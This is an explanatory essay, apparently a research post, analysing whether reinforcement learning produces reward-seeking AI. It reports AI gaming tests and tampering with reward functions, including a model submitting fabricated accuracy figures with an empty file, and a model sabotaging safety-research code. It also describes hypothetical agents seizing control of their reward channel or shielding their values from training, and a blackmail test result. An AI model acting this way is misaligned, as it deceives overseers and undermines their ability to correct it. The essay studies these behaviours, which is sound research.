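Turner's argument against valuing reward for its own sake can also become an argument for seeking it instrumentally. Under group relative policy optimization, the reward produces no update if every answer in a group gets full marks, because none of them is above the average. A model that wanted to protect its values from training would therefore have a reason to get full marks every time.

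Pope thinks the AI would probably want to control the button, if only to stop people from using it to change the AI's values. The AI would then be seeking power rather than reward, but the difference might not matter much to the button's owner.

### Agents that receive reward as an input

Turner limited his argument to model-free policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust a policy directly and don't plan with a model of the environment. The clearest case of a system built differently is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a perfectly general agent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes AIXI as sending actions to an environment and receiving observations and rewards in return. AIXI considers every program that could be generating what it receives, and gives a program that is n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

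AIXI is a reward-maximizer by construction, because reward appears in its rule for choosing actions, whereas the Canberra policy's formula contains only a weight and an input. Nobody can build AIXI, since it would need unlimited computation. Turner agrees that AIXI maximizes reward, but thinks this has no practical relevance, because he knows of no real training method whose policies approach AIXI as they improve.

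In 2022 Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that advanced agents don't have to be AIXI to behave this way. Cohen explained the argument on the Hear This Idea podcast with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as reward. The agent can explain its past rewards with the distal hypothesis, that reward is the number on the box, or the proximal hypothesis, that reward is the number the camera reads. Both fit the past perfectly because nothing has ever come between the box and the camera.

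The agent can find out which hypothesis is right by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, so the agent will adopt the proximal hypothesis. It can then get the most reward by always keeping a 1 in front of the camera and making sure that nobody can interfere.

The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as a human does.
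2. It is likely to plan rationally under uncertainty, weighing the costs of learning something against the benefits.
3. It is unlikely to have a large built-in bias against the proximal hypothesis and in favour of the distal one.
4. The experiment that separates the two hypotheses is cheap, whichever of them is true.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough kinds of action open to it can probably manage it.
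6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in a game, if winning is possible.

The last two assumptions are about whether the agent could overcome human resistance, so the first four matter most for what it would try to do. The second and fourth depend on whether the test's expected gain exceeds the reward the agent gives up to run it. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6, the agent gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of only 0.01, and running the test means losing one step's reward. If the hypothesis is true, the agent can gain an extra 0.4 on every later step. The test is worthwhile when 0.01 × 0.4 × N is more than 0.6, where N is the number of steps left, so an agent should run it if it cares about more than 150 further steps, but not if it cares about only the next five. For this reason, Cohen suggests short-sighted agents as a safety measure. He has also designed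 a pessimistic agent that violates the second assumption by asking a human mentor to act whenever all its own options look bad.

The third assumption fails in some settings, as Cohen acknowledges. An agent that has only seen chessboards can explain its rewards with "winning at chess earns reward". The proximal hypothesis must also describe a planet, a computer and a memory cell. Under AIXI's weighting, a hypothesis that took 100 more bits to describe would start out about 10³⁰ times less likely, and the agent would never test it. But an agent that works in the real world has to model computers and cameras anyway, so the proximal hypothesis takes few extra bits to describe.

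Turner would presumably question whether a trained agent forms hypotheses about reward in order to get it. Cohen, also speaking to Hear This Idea, answers with the example of an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to learn early in each game what counts as success and then pursue it. It therefore has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it could interfere with whatever it observes. A chatbot that learned what to do from users saying "perfect, that's great" would be in the same position.

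This is a good argument that some tasks require a policy to pursue a score deliberately. It is less clear that the policy would do the same in other tasks. One critic gives the example of a monk who realizes that narcotics would feel better than any meditation, but declines them because they would change what he cares about. Someone can also chase points in a video game just because they like video games. Cohen replies that the reason doesn't matter, because it is deliberate optimization either way. That is fair if the question is whether the agent seeks reward in games. But we also need to know what it will do in the rest of its work, and Cohen can only suggest that it would try a strategy that had served it so well and find that it worked there too.

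### Planning and tree search

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, combines a trained network with a search through possible continuations of the game. At each position s in the search, it tries the move a that maximizes

Q(s, a) + u(s, a)

Here Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached after that move, and u is a bonus for moves the search has not explored much. The network, trained on the results of earlier games, estimates these values.

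Gwern and Turner disagree about whether this system optimizes reward. Gwern argues that it does, because a long enough search reaches the actual ends of games and corrects any mistakes in the network's estimates, so the network only saves time. Go programs of this kind also give up territory when they are ahead, because their reward depends on winning and not on the margin. They choose a move that wins by half a point with probability 0.95 over one that wins by 20 points with probability 0.8.

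Turner replies that the search maximizes the network's estimates, not the reward signal. The system's objective might be something that correlated with reward in training, such as winning or capturing pieces. He agrees that the case would be different if the system relied mostly on searching directly on reward.

In this case they disagree less than they seem to. Gwern is right that AlphaZero pursues wins and drops lesser habits that get in the way. But its model of the world contains only a board, so it can't represent a plan to tamper with the computer that records the result. Cohen makes the same observation about chess agents. He would say such an agent believes reward comes from winning, and he thinks someone who says it just wants to win means the same thing.

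Developers can also add a search for reward to a policy that does not itself pursue reward. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes several answers and a program returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The combined system selects for reward even if the language model has never represented a grader.

People plan with rich models of the world, but they don't always seem to pursue reward. They often sacrifice themselves for others, and many say they would refuse a machine that gave them a lifetime of perfect simulated experiences. Some defenders of the reward-maximizing view think people do optimize for reward but do it badly. For example, someone considering the machine might picture their family's distress so vividly that it outweighs all the pleasure they would have inside. That is possible, but an explanation like this can fit almost any choice. A simpler reading is that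 planning makes an agent better at getting what it wants, whether or not that is reward.

### Learning to respond to reward

Gwern's best example shows that even a policy-gradient algorithm can produce a policy that adapts to reward. Suppose only the left of two levers usually gives reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever. If we stop training and swap the levers, it keeps pulling the left one forever. If training resumes, it slowly unlearns the habit, and it takes about as long to adjust to each later swap.

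We can use the same algorithm to train a network that has a memory and receives the history of its rewards as an input, swapping the levers from time to time. If we then freeze its weights and swap the levers again, it pulls the wrong lever a few times and then abruptly switches to the other one. This is a fixed-weights response, a change in behaviour that needs no further training.

The network can do this because it has learned something equivalent to keeping track of the odds. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and the odds that the levers have just been swapped start at about 1 to 1,000. An unrewarded pull of the lever that was good is four times as likely if the levers have been swapped, so it multiplies the odds by four. Five in a row multiply them by 4⁵ = 1,024, which makes a swap slightly more likely than not, and the policy should now try the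 other lever.

A much simpler rule, "change levers after five failures", would behave almost the same way here. Gwern makes this point too, arguing that training can replace a compute-heavy calculation with a habit that needs little compute. So the abrupt change shows that the policy is sensitive to reward, but not that it plans. The skill also might not carry over to a grader that was nothing like a lever.

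*General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to generalize to multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can extract this model from the agent's policy. The better the agent performs, or the more complex its goals, the more accurate the model must be. Turner's restriction to model-free training is therefore less reassuring than it might seem, because a model-free algorithm can produce a policy that contains a model. But a robot can use a model of the world to find trash as easily as to find the button, so the theorem doesn't establish what the policy's goal is.

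### What pretraining changes

In 2022 Turner argued that reward-seeking would have to start early in training to become a policy's main goal. He assumed that the policy wouldn't know what reward was at first, and that by the time it found out, it would already care about other things. This assumption was reasonable for the robots he had in mind, but he noted that he hadn't analysed what would happen if someone pretrained a language model first.

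Turner has since dropped that argument. Pretraining exposes language models to text about reward, graders and reinforcement learning before their own reinforcement learning begins. If a model is already inclined to think about getting a high score, training can reinforce that thought just as it reinforces the robot's thoughts about trash. Turner now considers it more likely than he did in 2022 that models will come to optimize reward, partly because pretraining text also contains the stereotype of a smart AI that always seeks reward, and a model that regards itself as a smart AI might act accordingly.

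For example, a model might begin an answer to a programming problem with "the tests probably only use short lists" and then write a program that passes. Training reinforces the remark as much as the program. Such remarks become more common if answers containing them pass more often than other answers. If both pass equally often, training doesn't change how common the remarks are, on average.

Turner still thinks it is a mistake to say that reinforcement learning produces reward-maximizers by definition, and he still predicts that ordinary training won't turn a model into one. But his mechanism no longer favours that prediction. For language models, the mechanism he used to explain why thoughts about reward would be missing when training began now explains how training could strengthen them.

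### Which premises hold for which algorithms

The inference from selection to wanting isn't valid for any algorithm, but some systems pursue reward for other reasons:

| System | How reward affects its choices | Does it pursue reward? |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | It maximizes the reward it predicts | Yes, by construction |
| Tree search in a board game | It maximizes an estimate of the game's result | Yes, but only as a win within the game |
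| Simple policy-gradient network with no reward input | Only through past updates | No |
| Policy-gradient network that sees its past rewards | Through past updates, and as evidence of what pays | It can learn to, at least for changes like those in training |
| Pretrained language model | Through past updates, and through what it knows or reads about graders | It may, if training reinforced thoughts about reward |

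The convergence theorems require exploration that real training doesn't provide, so they don't settle the question for language models. Cohen's premise that an agent must find out what counts as success holds for tasks where the goal changes and the policy can observe how it is doing, as is often the case for a coding model that runs tests and reads the results. Cotra's premise that training keeps pushing against any motive that reduces reward holds for policy-gradient training as long as the policy sometimes tries the higher-reward behaviour. Language models can easily meet that condition, because they can already produce responses a grader would score highly before reinforcement learning starts.

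## What makes training favour reward-seeking over habits?

A pretrained language model can approach the same task in several ways. When asked to fix a bug, it might start editing the code immediately or first consider what the tests will check. Reinforcement learning makes some approaches more common and others rarer, so whether a policy becomes a reward-seeker depends partly on how fast each approach spreads.

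### Advantage times probability

Suppose a policy chooses between several strategies, and strategy i has an adjustable weight θᵢ. A function called the softmax turns the weights into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(θᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(θⱼ)

With two strategies, this reduces to the formula for "Canberra" and "Sydney". The average reward is r̄ = Σⱼ pⱼrⱼ, where rⱼ is the reward for strategy j. Increasing θᵢ slightly raises pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers every other pⱼ at the rate pᵢpⱼ. Adding up the effects on the average reward gives

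∂r̄/∂θᵢ = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

Policy-gradient training changes each weight in proportion to this quantity. The part in brackets is the strategy's advantage, or how much better it does than the policy's current average. The advantage is multiplied by pᵢ because the policy learns only from what it tries. A strategy's weight therefore grows quickly if the strategy beats the average and the policy already uses it often.

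Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* works out what this implies for two strategies that earn the same reward. Suppose strategies A and B both earn 1 and a third strategy, failing, earns 0. The policy starts out using A 30% of the time and B 10% of the time, and fails the other 60%. The average reward is 0.4, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.6. But the push on each strategy's weight is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.18 for A and only 0.06 for B. If training continues in small steps until the policy fails only 10% of the time, it will use A 80% of the time and B still only 10%.

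Geodesic proves that under these dynamics the ratio between the two strategies keeps growing as long as any worse strategy remains. If A and B start out equal, whichever the policy happens to sample more often in the first few batches pulls ahead. Chance matters most when the batches are small and the steps are large.

The result depends on giving each strategy its own weight, which a real network doesn't do. In the replicator equation, a simpler model from evolutionary biology, each share grows at a rate equal to its advantage, so A and B would stay at three to one. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi point out that replicator models also usually average away the randomness of training. But reward doesn't correct the initial imbalance between A and B in either model.

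### Two motives with the same reward

A and B could also be two motives for doing the same thing. One copy of a model might fix bugs because it wants to help the user, and another because it wants the tests to pass. Cotra's argument already allowed for this, and *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proves a version of it in which selection in a sandbox favours a policy that always does the task, whatever objectives its designers gave it.

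Geodesic simulated a policy with an ineffective motive, an aligned one and a misaligned one. The aligned and misaligned motives succeeded equally often in training, but the misaligned one failed in new situations. Three runs that started with different mixtures of these two motives had identical success rates throughout training. In new situations, only the run that started with more of the aligned motive did well.

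Developers therefore can't infer the motive from the training curve, and the model's starting point may matter a great deal. An experiment with supervised training, in which a model imitates example answers, shows how the starting point can matter. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that Chloe Li and colleagues began with two identical models and trained them on different documents about the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie de Meaux. One model's documents attributed the preferences to pro-American values, and the other's attributed them to affordability. Both models were then trained on the same statements of those preferences. Afterwards, the first model took more pro-American positions on policy, while the second preferred accessible products even in art and fashion. The researchers haven't tested whether such differences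 survive reinforcement learning.

When two strategies earn different rewards, the starting point matters less in the long run. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest attempts succeed on 80% of tasks and specification gaming succeeds on all of them. Suppose the policy starts out trying honestly 20% of the time, gaming 2% of the time, and failing the rest. The average reward is 0.18. Honest work takes over first, because the push towards it is 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.18) = 0.124, while the push towards gaming is 0.02 × (1 − 0.18) = 0.016.

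But once the policy is honest 98% of the time and games the test the other 2%, the average reward is 0.804. Honest attempts now score slightly below average, so training pushes the policy towards gaming. The push is weak, about 0.004, and with eight answers to a prompt there is an 85% chance that none of them games the test, in which case nothing reinforces gaming. A real training run might well end before the policy switched. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes a related case for influencing what a model tries early in training, since exploration determines which motives the reward function evaluates.

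### The Price equation

Motives and habits don't come in neat lists with a weight for each. A more general way of tracking them comes from the biologist George Price, who published an equation in 1970 for how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the same equation for a language model:

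ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

Here s is the amount of the trait in an answer. If the trait is mentioning the tests, for example, s could be 1 for an answer that mentions them and 0 for any other. T is the average of s over everything the model might write, and ΔT is how much one update changes T. The weighting ω is the answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before.

The covariance is the selection term, and it is positive if the update favours answers that have more of the trait. For example, if 20% of answers mention the tests, an update might make each of these 1.2 times as likely and every other answer 0.95 times as likely. The probabilities still add up to 1 (0.2 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 1). The average of the product ωs is 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24, and subtracting the original 0.2 gives a covariance of 0.04, which is the increase in the share of answers that mention the tests,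 from 20% to 24%.

The other term, E[ω Δs], is called transmission and covers changes in the trait within the same answer. Whether a given answer mentions the tests can't change, so the term is zero for that trait. It may not be zero for a trait inside the network. A model might keep writing exactly the same program while the process behind it changed from a habit to a calculation about the grader. Reward-seeking would then increase even though no answer had become more common.

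Both terms follow from the definitions alone, so the equation holds for any update. Soubki and colleagues therefore describe it as a method of accounting, not forecasting. Predicting whether reward-seeking will spread requires explaining why answers that involve it would earn more reward, and would keep earning more as the rest of the policy improves.

### Why varied training could help reward-seeking

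The essay *Physics of RL* (2026) offers a toy model of exactly this. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about how to get reward and those that don't. The expected reward is

R = pa + (1 − p)b

where p is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, a is the average reward of such attempts, and b is the average reward of attempts that rely on local habits. Each of the three is a logistic function of its own adjustable weight, z for p, x for a and y for b. Following the slope of expected reward then changes the weights at these rates:

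z: p(1 − p)(a − b)

x: p a(1 − a)

y: (1 − p) b(1 − b)

A constant in front of each rate, which the essay calls learnability, sets how quickly that weight can change.

The first rate is positive when reward-seeking earns more reward than habit. The other two describe improvement through practice. Reward-seeking improves only when the policy attempts it, and habits improve only when the policy relies on them. At first the policy relies on habits almost all the time, so they get nearly all the practice. Training can still favour reward-seeking in a single environment if it starts out earning enough more reward than habits and habits improve slowly, or if it starts with no advantage but improves very quickly.

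Reward-seeking may have an advantage over habits when the policy trains in many environments. Working out what the grader rewards in one game might help in another, while knowing that one game's levers are on the left does not. The essay therefore allows learning in one environment to carry over to others, and its main example assumes that reward-seeking carries over well and habits hardly at all.

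For a worked example, suppose that reward-seeking makes up 1% of attempts and earns 0.8 on average, while habits earn 0.5. All the learnabilities are 1, reward-seeking carries over perfectly, and habits don't carry over. With N identical environments, the rates for z and x are then N times as large, and the rate for y stays the same. Solving the equations numerically gives the following, with time in the model's own units:

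| Time | Reward-seeking, 1 environment | Reward-seeking, 100 environments | Average reward of habits, 100 environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1% | 4% | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1% | 12% | 0.71 |
| 5 | 1% | nearly 90% | 0.73 |

With one environment, habits catch up with reward-seeking at about time 6.5. By then reward-seeking has grown from 1% to only 1.01% of attempts, and it starts to decline. With 100 environments, reward-seeking takes over before the habits catch up, and the habits then stop improving because the policy rarely uses them.

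While p is small, the course of training depends only on N multiplied by p. If reward-seeking started at 0.1% instead of 1%, it would take about 1,000 environments to produce the same takeover. This is why the essay's log-log plot of the number of environments needed against the starting share is roughly a straight line. Simulations with up to 10,000 non-identical environments gave a similar pattern.

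Perfect transfer is a generous assumption. If an update in one environment has a tenth of its usual effect in each of the others, 100 environments speed up the learning of reward-seeking by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, rather than 100. Habits would also be learned faster if they transferred at all, so the advantage reward-seeking gets from more environments depends on the difference in how well the two transfer.

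Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, presents a more formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the team checked it on several models and training pipelines. The framework predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward, even when compute is held fixed.

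The condition about compute matters because adding environments to the toy model also adds training. With a fixed budget, a developer who doubles the number of environments halves the practice each local habit gets, while a strategy that works everywhere gets as much practice as before. The prediction also fits the rise in reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured over an OpenAI training run, though the rise alone doesn't show that variety caused it.

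### Other dispositions that transfer

*Physics of RL* compares reward-seeking only with habits that are specific to one environment. One reader of the essay objected that arithmetic also generalizes well, and nobody would call it reward-seeking. Care, honesty or a wish to do what the user asked could also generalize well without being reward-seeking.

There is some evidence from OpenAI that training on one kind of task can improve a model's behaviour on others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training*, OpenAI added a small amount of reinforcement learning on conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness and fairness, and the model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone improved results on tests for reward hacking and deception, and training without any health or science data improved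 results on health. So if varied training favours whatever transfers, it could also favour good dispositions, provided they don't reduce the policy's reward.

Varied training can also replace a habit with the pursuit of a goal other than reward. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes a small agent that learns to find cheese. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent first learned to wander up and left, then to always head for the top-left region, and finally to go straight to the cheese wherever it was. Because the cheese's location varied, the corner habit was a poor way to earn reward, but the agent could replace it by tracking the cheese and didn't need to represent a grader.

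Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioral selection model, on which *Physics of RL* builds, is compatible with all these outcomes. In this model, training selects a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that gets it selected. The pattern's initial likelihood also affects the result, much as a prior does in Bayesian updating. "Motive" is only a label for whatever best predicts the AI's choices, so the term doesn't imply that the network contains a distinct part for each motive.

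In the simplest case, the odds of two motives after training are their odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of their fitness. If wanting reward starts out one-ninth as likely as wanting to help, it stays one-ninth as likely when both are equally fit, and becomes one-third as likely when it is three times as fit over the whole of training. These figures leave out Geodesic's feedback effect, which would favour the more common motive further.

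Reward-seeking is also just one of the kinds of fitness-seeking that training could produce, and Redwood Research sees little reason to single it out. So varied training and the pressure in Cotra's argument both give more reason to expect a policy that acts on its beliefs about the grader than one that values reward for its own sake.

The toy model also leaves out the effect of reasoning about a grader on the length of an answer. This reasoning makes answers longer, and some training penalizes length, so a quick habit could have an advantage even if it earned slightly fewer points. But in the model, getting better at the task in the ordinary way does nothing for reward-seeking attempts. In practice, a policy that knows what the tests check still needs to be able to write the code, so improvements in ordinary skill should help both. According to the essay, including this shared benefit would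 make reward-seeking more likely to take over.

It isn't clear how to measure most of these quantities. Attempts don't divide cleanly into reward-seeking and habitual ones, and a model may reason about its grader without writing that down. The essay suggests starting with small models in which researchers can set the initial share of reward-seeking attempts and the gap in reward, then checking whether reward-seeking spreads as the equations predict. That seems more promising than fitting the equations to a finished commercial model.

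### Traits that the reward ignores

The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats. Soubki and colleagues use the foxes to illustrate what they call trait hitchhiking, in which a trait spreads because it tends to accompany high reward, even though the grader does not score it.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Except in a control group, each question came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D". The model earned reward for a correct answer, whether or not it agreed with the hint. The hints were correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 questions per update and eight answers per question, and they repeated every condition three times.

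Afterwards, the researchers gave the models 512 questions with hints that were always wrong. They asked each question twice, with a different wrong hint each time, to see whether the answer followed the hint. Models whose training hints had been correct at least half the time followed almost every hint. The other models, including those trained without hints, rarely followed them.

Every condition used the same underlying problems and the same grading rule, so the rule alone can't explain the difference. With four options, random guessing is right 25% of the time, so a model that is bad at arithmetic does much better by copying a hint that is right half the time. Training reinforced copying, and the models kept doing it when it no longer worked. This is a clear example of a learned heuristic, because a model that was seeking reward and could do the sums would have had no reason to follow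 the wrong hints.

The Price equation accounted for the change in hint-following to within 0.033 on average. Since the equation is true by definition, this mainly shows that the researchers' sampling was good enough to estimate its terms.

They also tracked internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model as it trained on arithmetic word problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into simpler components, and picked 15 features by how strongly each correlated with reward at the start. Features with a positive correlation generally became more active, and those with a negative correlation became less active. Most of this change happened in the first three to five updates, while the model's accuracy kept improving for longer. A trait's early correlation with reward may therefore be a poor guide to what happens to it later.

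Soubki and colleagues made the measurement possible by training only the layers above the one they were measuring, which forced the transmission term to be zero. In ordinary training the lower layers change too, so a feature that represented thoughts about a grader at the start might represent something else by the end. Researchers would have to solve that problem before they could track how reward-seeking develops inside a network.

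### Training on answers with nothing wrong in them

Copying earned extra reward in the hint experiment. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), by Ariana Azarbal, Alex Turner and colleagues, studies a model that got no reward for gaming tests. The researchers used a prompt that encouraged the model to game the tests in coding problems, and discarded every answer that did so. They then trained the model to imitate the remaining, honest answers without the encouraging prompt. Afterwards, the model gamed tests more often than it had before training.

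The honest answers probably still contained traces of the prompt, such as extra attention to what the tests would check. The filter checked only whether an answer cheated, so it could keep answers written with cheating in mind. This was supervised training, but the same thing could happen in reinforcement learning, because even if the grader catches every cheat, training still reinforces all the reasoning in the answers that pass.

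Filtering has similar problems in other settings. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied traits that a version of Google's Gemini had picked up by imitating another model's answers, such as confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail people in a contrived test. Replacing the answers to some small sets of prompts with a different model's answers removed these traits, but dropping the same prompts from training didn't. The traits evidently came from more of the data than a filter could identify.

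An inaccurate grader may not necessarily produce a bad disposition. Inoculation prompting is based on this idea: developers tell the model during training that an unwanted behaviour is acceptable. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested it in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding tasks whose tests it could game. When the model learned to game the tests without this prompting, it also began to misbehave in unrelated evaluations, for example by sabotaging code for safety research.

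Adding one line to the prompt saying that gaming the tests was acceptable reduced this wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, even though the model still gamed the tests more than 99% of the time. So two models could earn the same reward by gaming the tests, yet behave very differently elsewhere.

In terms of the Price equation, the prompt changes which dispositions correlate with reward. Without it, a model can game the tests only by going against what the developers want, and training reinforces whatever disposition leads it to do so. The prompt lets a model game the tests while following instructions, so there is less pressure to replace instruction-following with another disposition. Redwood Research makes the same point, saying that inoculation prompting can help aligned motives become almost as fit as any others. But developers can only permit behaviour they have thought of, and a capable policy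 may find other ways to game a grader.

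## Does cheating on tests show that a model wants reward?

Language models often pass tests by cheating, but this does not by itself show that they want the score. Reward can also produce purposeful behaviour in agents that have no concept of a score, as researchers first showed with small networks that play video games.

### The coin and the cheese

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

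The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. A later paper on the same game, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that such an agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A program that picked rightward moves and jumps at random bumped into the coin in 55.50%.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's critic, the part that learns to predict future reward and guides the updates to the policy. Its predictions were highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin didn't noticeably change them. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. An agent pursuing its own predicted reward would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. This agent had learned to go right, not to pursue the coin or the critic's estimate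 of reward.

Another of their agents got reward only for opening chests, each of which needed a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it made sense to collect every key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

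More varied training makes the agent more likely to go for the coin, and putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels had a large effect. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere. These agents pursue coins, but nothing suggests that they pursue reward.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues (2023) looked inside a similar network that steers a mouse through a maze. In training, the cheese was always in a 5 × 5 region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

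The team collected about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used only three distances between the fork, the cheese and the corner was right 82.4% of the time, with over a third fewer errors. Even after the team accounted for walking distance, the mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, as if seeing cheese nearby triggered the behavior.

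A layer about halfway through the network had 128 channels, each a grid of numbers laid out like the maze. Eleven of them tracked the cheese. When the team replaced the values in those eleven with values from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the swap changed the move in only 11%. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers was often enough to send the mouse to a chosen part of the maze.

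Both experiments favour learned heuristics. Training had strengthened a tendency to move towards things that came with reward, and the tendency persisted when those things no longer did. The maze network also fits shard theory well, since it had at least two such tendencies and the situation determined which one prevailed. These results show that reward doesn't have to become a policy's objective. But the networks' only inputs were images of a game, without reward or any text about graders, whereas a language model starts reinforcement learning having already learned far more, including from text about graders.

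### What a hardcoded answer can mean

Cheating by language models is usually called "reward hacking", a term with two meanings. One is specification gaming, or scoring well by an unintended route. The other is trying to increase the reward number itself, for its own sake. The obvious example of the second is reward tampering, such as overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the largest possible number. On his website, turntrout, Turner traces the ambiguity to a 2016 definition by Dario Amodei and colleagues. He argues that nearly all the reward hacking people have seen in language models is specification gaming, so it doesn't count against his view.

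Suppose a model has to write a function that recognises prime numbers, and the visible tests check 7, 10 and 13. The model writes a function that looks up those three numbers and returns the expected answers. It could have written this same program for either of two reasons. Similar code might have passed in training, which reinforced the habit of copying expected answers into programs. Or the model might have worked out that the tests determine its score and that a lookup table is the easiest way to pass.

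A program that hardcodes test answers is evidence of reward-seeking only to the extent that a reward-seeker would be more likely to write it than a model that hardcodes out of habit. If the habitual model would hardcode answers in 60% of tasks and a reward-seeker in 75%, seeing one hardcoded answer raises the probability of reward-seeking from 50% to 56%. Seeing the model do it a hundred times doesn't help much, because a model with a strong enough habit would also do it a hundred times.

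The model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it wants reward. Turner points out that the model might write "to get higher reward, I should do X" for at least four reasons. It may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or imitating the way AIs talk in its pretraining text. It may also want reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models and found an explicit rationale in 72% of the episodes where they cheated. In one task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small model and report its accuracy. It read the script that would check its submission, worked out that the script never loaded the trained model, and submitted plausible accuracy figures with an empty model file. In its reasoning, it described this as prioritizing a valid submission because time was short.

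*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that recent models often reason about how people evaluate them and cheat on purpose to get high reward. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, likewise reports that models know users don't want them to cheat, and disavow cheating when asked. Much of this cheating is therefore deliberate, and a model that reads the checker and adapts to it is at least behaving like a reward-seeker on that task. But this doesn't make it a reward-maximizer, and training could have reinforced a disposition to plan ways past checkers.

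Language models also pick up simple habits from reward. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes how OpenAI built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" persona, and this grader happened to score answers higher when they mentioned creatures such as goblins. The models learned to mention goblins, OpenAI used some of their answers to train new models, and several models ended up mentioning goblins obsessively. A desire for reward would be an odd explanation, since the habit continued after the grader that had rewarded it was gone.

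### Rewriting the reward function

Reward tampering should be more informative than cheating on tests, because an agent that looks for its own reward function has presumably represented it, while a program that passes the tests but fails its task might come from a coding habit. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) tested this by gradually nudging Claude towards modifying its own reward function. According to Turner, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials, even though the reward function was clearly broken, and he considers this exactly what his view predicts.

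*CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark paper by Phan, Yang and colleagues, instead takes the same experiment as evidence that rewarding simpler kinds of gaming can generalize to tampering. The two readings are compatible. By Turner's count, the model tampered about 0.024% of the time, which is enough to show that tampering can emerge but far too rare to show the reliable preference that defines a reward-maximizer.

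The result is weaker evidence about reward-seeking. A model might care how its grader scores it and still not tamper with the reward function, because it expects someone to notice or because tampering would violate its other values. The experiment is also more than two years old, and current models are much better at using computers.

Gaming and tampering can be hard to tell apart in coding tasks. An agent that edits the test file has altered its grader, but it may have treated that file as more code to fix. Thaman counts editing a verifier as tampering and hardcoding answers to visible checks as a separate category, and gives examples of both from the models' reasoning. Turner's claim that people have seen "basically pure specification gaming" therefore seems a little too strong, though an edited test file is still weak evidence that a model wants reward for its own sake.

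### How often current models cheat

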